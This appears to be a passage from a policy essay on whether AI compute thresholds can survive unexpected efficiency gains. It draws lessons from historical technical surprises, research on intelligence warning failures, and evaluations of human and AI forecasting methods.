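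The original figure assumed the methods and computers of 1977. It may have been reasonable for those methods, and became a bad forecast only when people took it as a guarantee about the future. Computers improved enormously after 1977, but mathematicians also found much better ways to factor, including the quadratic sieve. Atkins, Graff and colleagues describe using a refined form of it on RSA-129 in *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*. A compute threshold makes the same unstated assumption, because 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP corresponds to a level of danger only for the training methods in use when someone chose the number.

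A much better forecast was possible by 1993. O'Reilly's *The RSA Challenge* gives the dates on which people factored a series of test numbers:

| Number of digits | Factored |
|---|---|
| 100 | April 1991 |
| 110 | April 1992 |
| 120 | June 1993 |
| 129 | April 1994 |
| 130 | April 1996 |
| 140 | February 1999 |
| 155 | August 1999 |

From 1991 to mid-1993 the factoring record grew by about nine digits a year. Extending that pace gives June 1994 for RSA-129, within two months of the actual date. The trend did not predict the date for the next test number, which was only one digit longer but was factored two years later. Still, anyone following these results in the mid-1990s could see that 512-bit keys were close to being broken. A 512-bit number has 155 digits, so the last row of the table shows a number at the export limit being factored, five months before the government dropped that limit.

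### The Soviet bomb of 1949

The centrifuge, the cluster and the quadratic sieve were all better methods, while the first Soviet atomic test, on 29 August 1949, involved no new method. American officials already knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build a bomb, but they were wrong about when it would succeed.

In July 1948 CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter sent President Truman a now-declassified estimate of when the Soviet Union would have its first bomb. The most probable date was mid-1953, and the earliest remotely possible date was mid-1950. Langan Riekhof and Lin, who cite this memorandum, say the test came at least five years early, but by the memorandum's own dates it came about four years before the most probable date and about a year before the earliest. The second error is more serious for planning, because the test came too soon even for officials who had prepared for the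 estimate's worst case. A CIA paper dated 20 September 1949, three weeks after the explosion, repeated the same two dates.

A belief that uranium ore was scarce contributed to the error. Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union lacked good ore and might need up to 20 years to build a bomb. But Soviet engineers found enough ore in Eastern Europe and at home. They also knew that the bomb worked and had a great deal of stolen information about how to build it. AI developers similarly learn that a new capability is possible when a leading company announces it, even if the company keeps the method secret.

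### How often technology jumps

The choice of cases above exaggerates how often technical controls fail and how often experts foresee the failure. Historians rarely write about technologies that stayed scarce, and once something has happened, it is easy to find an old document that predicted it.

Plutonium production for nuclear weapons has remained fairly easy to monitor. In a 1960 study, the Atomic Energy Commission noted that plutonium reactors were difficult to hide and needed more specialised equipment and more workers than centrifuges. That is still broadly true, so the centrifuge defeated controls on uranium enrichment but left controls on plutonium production useful.

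Many expected upheavals also never happened. In 1989 two chemists announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature, but other laboratories could not reproduce it. Langan Riekhof and Lin use this "cold fusion" claim as their example of a surprise that would have been revolutionary if true, and they caution that early reports of real breakthroughs can look much like errors or hype.

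Laser enrichment was a more credible threat, because it might have made uranium plants even smaller and harder to find than centrifuges had. GE Hitachi applied in 2009 for a licence to build the first commercial-scale plant. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* describes the project as already behind schedule, and the company had not committed to building the plant. Centrifuges remain the standard method, though lasers could still replace them. When news of the centrifuge spread in 1960, Time's *Atoms at Retail* suggested that Mao, Castro, Nasser "or whoever" might soon have a bomb. Centrifuges did become that accessible, but only a handful of countries have used them to build weapons.

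A fairer estimate needs a larger sample. In 2020, Katja Grace and her colleagues at the research group AI Impacts published the best-known attempt, using historical data on just under 40 technological trends, such as the span of bridges, the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the energy in a given weight of explosive. They measured each jump in years of progress at the previous pace. If the record bridge span had been growing by a metre a year and a new bridge beat it by 50 metres, that would be a jump of about 50 years.

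They found ten events that clearly delivered more than a century of progress, and dozens of smaller or less certain jumps. The ten include the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and a superconductor discovered in 1987. Several are simply very large structures, such as the steamship *Great Eastern* and the George Washington Bridge, which were built when someone decided to pay for them.

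If each trend covered a hundred years, ten events would mean roughly one large jump per 400 years of a given trend. The real rate for an average technology is probably lower, because many of the records are longer and the team chose many of the trends after people suggested they contained a jump. A big jump on one measure may also have only modest effects. The 1987 superconductor worked at a far higher temperature than earlier ones, and many people expected cheap levitating trains and lossless power lines, but neither became common.

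Large jumps are therefore rare, but this is only partly reassuring for AI because the survey measures a jump by how many years of normal progress it equals. AI efficiency already improves so fast that a jump must be enormous to equal many years of progress. If the compute needed for a capability falls threefold a year, ten years of progress is a gain of about 59,000-fold. A sudden hundredfold gain would not count even as a ten-year jump, but it would cut the compute needed for a capability from California's threshold to a tenth of the EU's.

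The controls on computers and encryption also failed without any dramatic breakthrough. Computer clusters grew steadily, and so did the size of the largest number factored. The centrifuge took 26 years to go from Beams's first success to the Union Carbide report. A better base rate for lawmakers would be the share of technical controls that stopped working within, say, 20 years. Calculating it would require a list that also includes the controls that held.

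### The comparison with AI

In all three cases, officials could change a threshold much faster than they could replace the metric behind it. For supercomputers, they raised the MTOPS limit six times from 1994 to 2002, but took 15 years from the first published warning to replace MTOPS. AI laws have the same weakness. The European Commission can amend its compute threshold, and California's agencies must review theirs every year, but adjusting a threshold won't help much if training compute becomes the wrong metric.

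Developers may also be able to get around AI compute rules much as people used clusters to get around computer controls that applied to one machine at a time. A rule that applies to one training run, or one large data centre, may miss work that a developer spreads over several models or sites. Spreading the work out is usually less convenient, as the Los Alamos officials said of clusters. How long that inconvenience protects a rule depends on how quickly the software improves.

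The nuclear case is a poorer guide to timing. Union Carbide thought that a government with a national programme would need at least five years to build a centrifuge plant from scratch. DeepSeek took about four months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model. In 1960 the governments took roughly a year to agree on secrecy, and an AI regulator that responded at that speed might be too late.

Centrifuges also need uranium, so inspectors could look for that when they could no longer rely on finding the plant. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip, but a more efficient training method needs fewer chips, and nearly all chips have harmless uses, while uranium gas has very few. Kemp's preferred solution, working on motives, is also harder to apply to AI. Diplomats can bargain with a few dozen governments about their security, but not with thousands of companies and research groups, most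 of which have no harmful intent and might build something dangerous anyway.

The cipher case differs because engineers could calculate the danger. Each bit added to a key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so engineers could work out what a search would cost the following year and publish test numbers that showed how close a break was. Nobody can similarly calculate the chance that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP will help someone make a biological weapon.

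AI may be easier to regulate than uranium in one respect, because regulators may see new dangers early. A better training method usually helps the largest developers as well as smaller ones, so a new danger may appear first in a model that the rules cover. Enrichment inspectors never had this warning, because a better centrifuge helps a poor country make the same bomb that rich countries already have, and inspecting the rich countries' plants doesn't reveal that it has done so.

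## What studies of intelligence failure found

Experts warned about centrifuges, computer clusters and short encryption keys years before governments fully adjusted their rules. Scholars of intelligence have long tried to explain why warnings so often fail, mostly by studying surprise attacks. Proctor (2024) reviews their work and defines a warning as something an intelligence service communicates to produce a response. By that definition, a warning can fail even when the analysts were right. The main theories differ on whether the usual problem is missing evidence, poor analysis or leaders who don't act.

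### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

On 7 December 1941 Japan attacked the American naval base at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii, killing more than 2,400 people. American codebreakers had been reading Japanese messages for months. *Pearl Harbor*, by the historian Roberta Wohlstetter (1962), examined why the United States was so unprepared despite having so much information.

She separated signals, the evidence that pointed to the attack, from noise, the irrelevant or misleading evidence that arrived with it. Some reports suggested that Japan would move against Southeast Asia, which it also did, and others that it would attack the Soviet Union, which it did not. After the attack, it was easy to pick out the messages that mattered. The National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* quotes her description of "an attack presaged by a mass and variety of signals".

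In a foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling attributed the danger to "a poverty of expectations", a habit of watching for familiar threats instead of likely ones. Both problems exist in AI research. The paper that introduced the Transformer in 2017 was one of many that reported a better design, and a regulator who expected progress to come from larger training runs had little reason to single it out.

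### Assumptions that filter the evidence

Before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, Israeli military intelligence had seen their forces gather. But it believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had the aircraft or missiles to strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. This belief, which Israelis later called "the Conception", let analysts explain each new sign as an exercise or a bluff. The political scientist Richard Betts, in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), blames the failure largely on disregarding indicators that contradicted official assessments.

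Officials who believe in a compute threshold could filter evidence in the same way. Suppose a model trained with 10^24 FLOP does surprisingly well on a dangerous task. An official who is sure that such ability needs 10^26 FLOP could assume that the test was too easy, or that the developer had trained the model on the answers. Such explanations are often correct, so a single result is unlikely to change the official's mind.

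In *Why Intelligence Fails*, Jervis (2010), a political scientist who had worked as a CIA consultant, studied two American intelligence failures. In 1978 the CIA was slow to see that the Shah of Iran might fall, and before the 2003 war American intelligence wrongly concluded that Iraq had active programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. Jervis rejects the popular explanations that the agency got most of its information on Iran from the Shah's secret police and that political pressure produced the mistake about Iraq. He argues that the analysts' inferences were not unreasonable, and that at several points they fit the available information better than the truth did.

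His main criticism is that analysts did not turn their beliefs into hypotheses that evidence could contradict. They assumed, for example, that the Shah would use force if he were in serious danger. Since he had not yet done so on a large scale, they inferred that the danger was limited, and almost nothing except his fall could have proved them wrong. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein had a history of using such weapons and deceiving inspectors, so analysts could take a lack of evidence as a sign that he had hidden them successfully.

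Jervis says analysts should have asked what they would expect to see if they were right. This matters because repeated failures to find something are evidence against it. Suppose the odds are 9 to 1 that a country has hidden weapons, and each independent search would have a 20% chance of finding them if they existed. Each search that finds nothing multiplies the odds by 0.8, so ten such searches reduce them to about even.

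Similarly, a lack of reports of dangerous AI models trained with little compute is reassuring only if somebody would probably have reported one. The lack of reports is stronger evidence about open models, whose developers often publish their training compute, than about models that a company uses only internally.

Jervis concludes that better analysis would have made the judgements in both cases less certain but not fundamentally different, and would not have led to an effective policy. He also criticises people who infer from a wrong answer that the method must have been bad, because the best-supported conclusion is sometimes false.

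### Leaders who hear a warning and do nothing

Betts puts most of the blame for major failures on leaders, who often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. In the Korean War, for example, Chinese troops first clashed with American-led forces on about 26 October 1950. By mid-November an interagency committee in Washington had given substantial warning that China was likely to intervene on a large scale. General Douglas MacArthur's forces kept advancing towards the Chinese border anyway, without preparing defences, and the main Chinese offensive began late that month.

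Leaders have understandable reasons for ignoring warnings. They have little time, and Betts recalls that even as a junior member of the National Security Council staff he could not read all the analysis relevant to his job. People who dismiss warnings are also usually right. Betts tells of a British official who served from 1903 to 1950 and was told every year that war was coming. "I denied it each time," he reputedly said. "I was only wrong twice." A forecaster who always extends the current trend in AI could likewise be right in most years and miss the rare breakthrough.

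Betts argues that the usual remedies are either impractical or create new problems. Giving every side in a policy debate equal resources to make its case, for example, strengthens mistaken arguments as well as good ones, and leaders without expertise have difficulty judging between experts who disagree. A minister would face this difficulty if two researchers disagreed about scaling exponents. Langan Riekhof and Lin recommend a permanent devil's advocate for policymakers. Betts considers such a role a mixed blessing, because leaders may learn to discount someone whose job is to disagree.

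Some remedies work against each other. A Senate committee criticised decision makers for relying on the latest raw reports instead of considered analysis, a practice that contributed to an intelligence failure over Cyprus in 1974. In the 1973 war, people made the opposite error and trusted the considered analysis over the raw signs. Reorganisation can also cause problems. CIA's *Enemies of Intelligence*, a review of a later book by Betts, notes that centres for combining analysis can reduce competition between analysts and create new barriers to sharing information.

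After the 1973 war, reformers in Israel proposed a special intelligence adviser to the prime minister, a central evaluation unit and several other changes. Betts lists an American equivalent for each, yet American intelligence had also failed to foresee the war. This is good evidence that such bodies don't guarantee success, though they may have prevented other failures that nobody counted.

### Attacks that officials prevented

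In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, compares intelligence failures with successes. He pairs Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later, when American codebreakers identified the target in advance and their commander believed them. Dahl finds that preventing an attack requires precise information about the plan and decision makers who are willing to listen. He argues that Wohlstetter was wrong to blame noise for the failure at Pearl Harbor, and that the problem was too little specific intelligence.

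*Preventing Terrorist Attacks*, Dahl's 2008 policy brief for the Belfer Center, applies the argument to terrorism. The agencies that failed to stop extremists from bombing the World Trade Center in New York in 1993 succeeded a few months later in breaking up a plot to bomb the United Nations headquarters and two road tunnels. The FBI had an informant among the plotters, and the earlier attack had made senior officials more willing to listen. In another case, a shop clerk reported a customer's video of men firing weapons and calling for jihad. The FBI put two informants in the group and watched it for 15 months before making arrests. Dahl infers that reorganising agencies and encouraging analysts to be more imaginative would do little to stop the next attack.

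Dahl's finding is partly a result of how he chose the cases. The police can rarely arrest plotters without specific information, so nearly every plot they stop will seem to show its value. Another problem, which comes up in a review by Burkett (2017), a CIA historian, is that the theory is hard to disprove. If leaders reject a warning, Dahl attributes this to a lack of clarity or detail in the intelligence, and he could say the same of any rejected warning.

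Recent events in AI support both sides. Before DeepSeek released R1, the evidence was public, but officials paid it too little attention, as Wohlstetter or Betts might have expected. The cryptographic weaknesses of late 2026 fit Dahl's account better, because the government acted on a specific report from the companies rather than on public rumours.

### Judging whether, and judging when

Grabo, an American intelligence analyst from the Vietnam War era, argues in the article *Strategic Warning* that evidence of an attack often becomes less clear as the date approaches, though people often assume the opposite. An army has to move troops and supplies weeks or months ahead, and it can rarely hide this completely. The final steps, such as issuing orders and ammunition, are much easier to hide. Analysts who wait for last-minute proof may therefore see a lull just before the attack.

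Grabo sees a warning as a judgement about evidence collected over a long period. Leaders learn from it that an attack is probable, even if nobody can say when it will come. She is most confident in judgements about whether an enemy is preparing to attack, less confident about whether it has finished preparing, and less confident still about when it will finish. She trusts forecasts of the attack date least.

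The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 shows the danger of waiting. The main forces were in place by 1 August, and American analysts judged them ready to invade. When Soviet leaders instead reached a tenuous political agreement with the Czechoslovak government, the analysts began to emphasize the threat less, although more troops were still arriving. The invasion began on the night of 20 August.

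Dates are unreliable partly because attackers change them. Grabo cites a study of 162 operations with a planned date, of which about 44% were late and 5% were early. A spy who correctly reported every planned date would have looked wrong about half the time. This happened to Hans Oster, a German intelligence officer who told the Dutch about nearly every date Hitler set for invading the West between November 1939 and May 1940. Hitler is said to have postponed the attack 29 times. Oster gave a week's notice of the real date, but the Dutch did not put their forces on alert.

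Repeated warnings lose credibility even when they are correct. In October 1969, analysts writing a regular American intelligence report began forecasting a major North Vietnamese offensive in Laos. After eight weeks they dropped the forecast because readers had started to question it. They renewed it in January, and the attack came in mid-February. Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, thought war was likely in May 1973. When it did not come, he lost credibility with his colleagues, and Betts reports that he could not persuade them in October.

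*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* treats the choice between warning now and waiting for more information as a decision problem. In a much simpler version, an analyst should warn if

p · L > (1 − p) · F

where p is the probability of the attack, L is the loss that an early warning would prevent, and F is the cost of a false alarm. If L is 20 times F, the analyst should warn whenever p is above about 4.8%. But about 20 out of 21 warnings issued at that probability would be false alarms. Sensible warnings about rare disasters will therefore usually look mistaken, and each one may make leaders less likely to believe the next.

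An AI adviser who warned every year of a breakthrough in low-compute training would face the same difficulty. The adviser could do better by warning that an assumption had weakened and explaining why, without naming a year. That warning could remain correct even if the breakthrough came late, though officials might find it easier to postpone a response.

### Hindsight and the missing cases

After a surprise attack, investigators almost always find that some warning had been available. Dahl's brief quotes the scholar James Wirtz, who calls this the "first law of intelligence failure". The law is less impressive than it sounds, because investigators don't search the files after uneventful days. Agencies collect so many reports that such a search would probably also find "warnings" of attacks that nobody had planned.

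Jervis acknowledges that studying only failures can't establish what causes them, because analysts who got the answer right may have had equally strong preconceptions. He also doubts that anyone can calculate how often intelligence fails, since both the failures and the total cases are hard to count. Dahl (2011), in *The Plots that Failed*, wrote that no major study of failed attacks appeared to exist. His later book lists 227 unsuccessful plots and attacks against American targets from 1987 to 2012.

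That list improves the record of successes, but it doesn't include false alarms. A correct warning can also look like one. If an enemy calls off an attack because it has lost the advantage of surprise, the warning appears to have been wrong. Burkett adds that the public may not hear about intelligence successes for 25 to 30 years. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, challenges the practice of sorting warnings into successes and failures at all. The existing cases are therefore better evidence of how warnings can fail than of how often they do, or of which remedy would prevent the most failures. (Experiments on analytic techniques can test some remedies more directly.)

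### Technical surprises without an enemy

Before Pearl Harbor, a spy or codebreaker could in principle have obtained the Japanese navy's plan because it already existed, but nobody can obtain an algorithm that has not been discovered. Dahl's advice to collect more specific information is therefore useful mainly after a discovery, when its developers know about it and officials do not. Before then, officials can only examine the assumptions behind a rule. Cline (2026) argues similarly in *This Is an Every-Service Problem* that the United States could track every object in space and still fail to notice that its basic assumptions were obsolete.

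Technical evidence is in some ways easier to work with than evidence about an enemy. Jervis points out that intentions may exist in only a few people's heads and can change quickly. How a training method works does not change in this way, and if its developers publish the method, another team can repeat the experiment. Nature also doesn't deceive anyone, although a company may hide a method from competitors and, as a result, from regulators.

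Grabo's advice about timing fits AI well, since the research published before o1 showed what might happen but not when. Her point about visible preparations applies less well. A developer planning a very large training run needs chips, buildings and electricity, which outsiders can see. A small team working on a method that needs little compute may make no preparations as visible as these.

Langan Riekhof and Lin sort strategic technological surprises into six categories by what people failed to anticipate. The table's last column applies the categories to compute thresholds.

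| What people failed to anticipate | Example | Possible surprise for a compute threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Revolutionary science | Prions, infectious agents without DNA or RNA | A new kind of learning algorithm needs far less compute |
| Timing | Code-breaking quantum computers arriving within a couple of years | An expected efficiency gain comes before officials can revise the rule |
| New applications | Hobby drones that direct artillery fire | Users give an existing model far more inference compute than its developer tested |
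| Rapid spread | Facebook's growth from a student network to a global news source | Competitors copy a frontier capability within months |
| Long-term side effects | Asbestos, which turned out to cause cancer | Cheap training creates too many developers for one office to oversee |
| Combined effects | The internet together with personal computers and smartphones | Better data, distillation and cheaper chips together bring a dangerous model below the threshold |

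Only revolutionary science requires an idea that experts had not expected. In the other categories, people could have identified much of what was coming, even if they misjudged its speed or consequences. A regulator who watches only for another breakthrough like the Transformer would therefore miss most of the categories in the table.

Langan Riekhof and Lin think a new technology itself is now less likely to come as a surprise, because so much innovation is open. In their view, public sources give ample early warning, and the hard part is working out which developments matter. Their account fits DeepSeek, but not the secret cryptography discoveries disclosed later in 2026. Officials need a direct relationship with the companies for discoveries like these, as well as a good system for reading papers.

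Contact with researchers won't be enough if officials don't act on what they learn. Langan Riekhof and Lin list several reasons officials might not act, including that the warning came too early or did not fit their agenda. They want reviews of technological surprises to examine why policymakers had no contingency plan, because policymakers can avoid responsibility for their inaction by blaming a lack of warning.

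Even that puts too much weight on individual leaders' attitudes. President Clinton had accepted the case against the limits on computer exports, but the law still required him to keep them.

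## Tests of warning and forecasting methods

Researchers have tested warning methods by giving different methods to comparable groups of people, or by scoring many forecasts against what happened. Most of the questions in these tests had a clear answer within a few months.

### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

After the attacks of September 2001 and the mistake about Iraqi weapons, Congress required American intelligence agencies to use structured analytic techniques. One of the best known, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), is supposed to stop analysts from only collecting support for their favourite explanation. The analyst draws a table with the hypotheses as columns and the evidence as rows, then rates from −2 to +2 how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis. Only the negative ratings count, and the hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks highest.

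Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) can give odd results because it ignores positive ratings. Suppose four pieces of evidence strongly support hypothesis A and one strongly contradicts it, so A scores −2. Of the same five pieces, one weakly supports hypothesis B, one weakly contradicts it and three are neutral, so B scores −1 and ACH ranks it above A.

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on 50 British analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. Half had just learned ACH and had to use it, while the other half could use any approach. All the analysts read about a man from an invented region whose four tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. They knew how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe, such as being employed or speaking a certain language, and which of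 these the man had. They estimated the probability that he belonged to each tribe. The correct answers, calculated with Bayes' theorem, were about 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

The ACH group's estimates were off by 26 percentage points on average and the other group's by 21, while random answers would have been off by 33. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14), but it is no evidence that ACH helped. The ACH group was much better at recognising which characteristics were informative, with a correlation of 0.68 between its ratings and the true values, against 0.17 for the other group. But within the ACH group, analysts who rated the evidence well were hardly more accurate in their estimates than those who did not.

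Both groups also gave four probabilities that should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other. When the analysts only had to judge whether the man came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, the totals were close to 100%. People tend to give an event more probability when it is divided into separate possibilities. An official who asks experts separately about a new architecture, a new training method and a new source of data could therefore get a much higher total than one who asks about "a breakthrough".

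Simple arithmetic helped more than ACH. If an analyst's answers are 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, they add up to 120%, and subtracting five points from each brings the total to 100%. This kind of correction reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9, a total improvement of 61%. Groups of two or three produced most of the gain from averaging.

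However, answering 25% for every tribe would have given an error of only 13.5 points, and repeating the population shares stated in the question would have given an error of 9.5. The typical analyst would therefore have done better by ignoring the evidence, and even the corrected average of 50 people was barely more accurate than the population shares.

Other tests of ACH were also unfavorable. Dhami et al. (2019) studied the written notes of 50 analysts doing a task of this kind and found that those trained in ACH skipped some of its steps. The evidence that ACH reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have increased errors. Whitesmith, a scholar of intelligence, found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people read the evidence.

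These experiments are small, and in the tribe problem all participants were given the possible answers and told that the evidence was true. They don't show whether drawing up a table helps people think of a hypothesis they would otherwise have missed. That would be the most valuable benefit for someone trying to anticipate a new kind of AI.

### Scoring real intelligence forecasts

Analysts do better on their own subjects. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from memoranda that a Canadian government secretariat had written for officials. The forecasts were well calibrated, so events given an 80% probability, for example, happened about 80% of the time. The analysts also discriminated well, giving higher probabilities to events that happened than to those that didn't. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones, and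 both groups did better on easier questions.

The analysts' main bias was underconfidence. Events they considered likely happened more often than the analysts predicted, and events they considered unlikely happened less often. Mandel and Barnes removed much of this bias afterwards by moving the probabilities closer to 0% or 100%.

That correction could do harm if an official applied it to rare events. One common formula changes a probability p to

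p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

where a is above 1 if forecasters are underconfident. With a set at 2 for illustration, a forecast of 75% becomes 90%, which may well be an improvement. But a forecast of 5% becomes 0.3%. If the 5% was a sound estimate of the chance of an AI breakthrough, a correction learned from ordinary questions would almost erase the warning. A good overall score wouldn't reveal the mistake.

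The Canadian record exists because the secretariat's analysts attached numbers to their forecasts and someone checked how accurate the forecasts were. Mandel and Irwin (2021) say in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations don't track their accuracy, so they don't know how good their forecasts are or which biases they have.

### The tournament that found the superforecasters

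From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, paid teams of academics to compete at forecasting world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. It recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to different conditions to measure the effect of each.

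Some volunteers took a course of less than an hour on probability and common errors of judgement. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports that the course improved their accuracy by 6 to 11% over the four years. An improvement of that size would lower an average Brier score of 0.20 to between 0.178 and 0.188. Practice and cognitive ability also improved accuracy, largely independently of the training.

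Working in teams helped more, raising accuracy by about 23% on average, according to Tetlock and Dan Gardner's 2015 book *Superforecasting*. After each year the project also grouped the most accurate 2% or so of its volunteers, whom it called superforecasters, into their own teams. Most of these superforecasters stayed near the top the following year, which would be very unlikely if they had only been lucky.

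Finally, the project combined everyone's forecasts, giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then moved the result closer to 0% or 100%. According to the book, the combined forecasts beat the tournament's official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. Those figures include the effects of training, teams and selection, so they don't measure what the calculation alone added.

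The evidence that open competitions beat professional intelligence analysts is weaker than many people believe. Some researchers reported that a prediction market inside the American intelligence agencies was more accurate than the agencies' traditional analysis, but Mandel (2019) advised readers to be "somewhat skeptical" of the result. His doubts carry some weight because he has urged the agencies to try such methods.

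### Forecasts of technology years ahead

Nearly all the tournament's questions had an answer within about a year, but a legislator may need to know whether a threshold will still make sense in ten years. Researchers can study longer forecasts by comparing old ones with what happened. In 2013 Shannon Fye, Carie Mullins and two colleagues made this comparison for a large collection of technology forecasts and tested nine possible influences on accuracy. Only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative methods such as trend extrapolation were the most accurate, and shorter-term forecasts were more accurate than longer-term ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. The forecasts were about as likely to expect a development too early as too late.

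In 2018 Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti assessed predictions from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020 and rated their accuracy as quite high. That rating may only mean that the predictions were easy. For example, a prediction in 1995 that armies would use better sensors in 2020 would have been correct but required little foresight.

In *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?*, a 2019 review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser concluded that old forecasts reveal very little about how well people can predict over decades. Many are too vague to score. Few include probabilities, so someone who thought each of 20 inventions had a 50% chance looks wrong about half of them, even if exactly ten appeared. There is usually no simple rule or rival forecast to compare them with, and many came from people who had put little effort into them.

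The finding about experts suggests that an official could ask specialists which technical changes are possible and use measured trends to estimate when they might happen. Trends can't date a real break from the trend, so in that case the official would have a list of possible changes but no estimate of their timing.

### Finding new fields in papers and patents

An agency can try to notice inventions soon after they are published instead of predicting them. In the early 2010s, IARPA's FUSE programme (Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition) funded software for this. The software scanned scientific papers and patents in more than one language and picked out technical areas that seemed to be emerging.

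The basic method tracks a technical term through the literature. Software records how often the term appears, who uses it and who cites the papers that contain it. It can also analyse the full text to identify whether scientists are proposing an idea, criticising it or treating it as a standard tool. Researchers train a model on older papers, have it predict which terms will become prominent, and score the predictions against later papers.

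In 2016, one FUSE team, led by Kathleen McKeown of Columbia University, published results based on 3.8 million full articles and the basic records of 48 million publications. Features from the full text predicted a term's later impact better than the basic records did, even though there were far fewer full articles, and combining the two worked best.

The software succeeded at predicting what scientists would write about, which can differ from what will matter. A term can spread because it is fashionable, and an important method can come from a company that publishes nothing. The software also has little data on a paper until other researchers start responding to it. It might have flagged the Transformer within a year or so because citations grew rapidly, but they wouldn't have shown that the design's advantage grew with scale.

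False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose a tool examines 10,000 new AI methods a year, two of which will change what a given amount of compute can do. If it flags 90% of the important methods and only 1% of the others, it will produce about 100 false alarms for every two correct ones. But a small team of experts could check 100 papers much more easily than 10,000, so the tool could still help them choose what to test.

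### AI systems as forecasters

An AI forecaster is usually a general-purpose model inside a program that makes it search for news, consider several scenarios and combine several answers. The claim that these systems match the best human forecasters rests mainly on two sources.

Metaculus gives AI systems and its own professional forecasters the same questions and hides the professionals' answers from the AI systems. It then compares the combined forecast of ten professionals with that of the ten best AI systems. A score of zero means that the two forecasts were equally accurate.

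| Season | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives a p-value of 0.935 for the latest gap between professionals and bots, so it could easily be chance. That doesn't prove there is no difference, but Metaculus's 95% interval for the spring season, calculated over 99 shared questions, was −4.87 to +2.37, which rules out a gap close to the 20 points of mid-2025. Four of the ten individual professionals still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

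The second source is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs. In February, FRI's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* still ranked the superforecasters first and projected that AI would catch up in November. In July, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems could no longer be statistically distinguished from the superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

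Good Judgment, which grew out of the IARPA project and sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed this in *Not So Fast* on the grounds that the superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, largely alone and with little chance to update. The AI systems have since answered different questions, and FRI uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with the superforecasters. FRI itself lists the old human baseline as a caveat. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment quotes a forecaster who makes another good point, that if enough AI systems enter, one will eventually pass the human score by chance.

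Another objection is that ForecastBench shows every entrant a recent market price on the market questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reanalyzed 527 entries and compared them with a forecaster who simply repeats that price. It found that 442 did significantly worse, and none did clearly better after it corrected for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each looked better than the price when tested separately.

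The same analysis has a more important result for anyone interested in unusual events. FRI runs its own simple AI models on identical questions with and without the price. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, they scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. There is no market price for a breakthrough that nobody has thought to ask about, so an AI system would have to forecast it without this help. (Most competitive systems can search the internet, so they should do better than these simple models.)

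Good Judgment's criticisms weaken the ForecastBench claim more than the Metaculus result, in which people and machines answered the same current questions. Metaculus forms its teams by calculation, so a group of experts who argued over each question might still beat the bots. The Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and bots, provides some further evidence. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Metaculus forecasters in July gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer contest. De Neufville reported that a bot was leading by 20 August, and AFP reported that AI systems finished first and second in September. On short, clear questions, then, the best AI systems and the best people are now about equally accurate.

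AI researchers disagree about whether AI forecasters will get much better. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, because so much of what happens is random. If they are right, the main advantages of AI forecasters will be speed and price, which are already large. In a test by Astral Codex Ten, one system estimated a 7% chance that the rate of colds in America would halve by 2040. It read 212 sources, took five minutes and cost $8. A rival system estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster 5 to 10%. The agreement is reassuring, but the forecasts can't be checked until 2040.

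### Harder questions

Regulators often need conditional forecasts, such as how likely it is that a dangerous model will still fall below a compute threshold if the government lowers it to 10^24 FLOP. Alexander reports that about a year ago FRI found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to expect gradual improvement but think the systems are still behind the best superforecasters.

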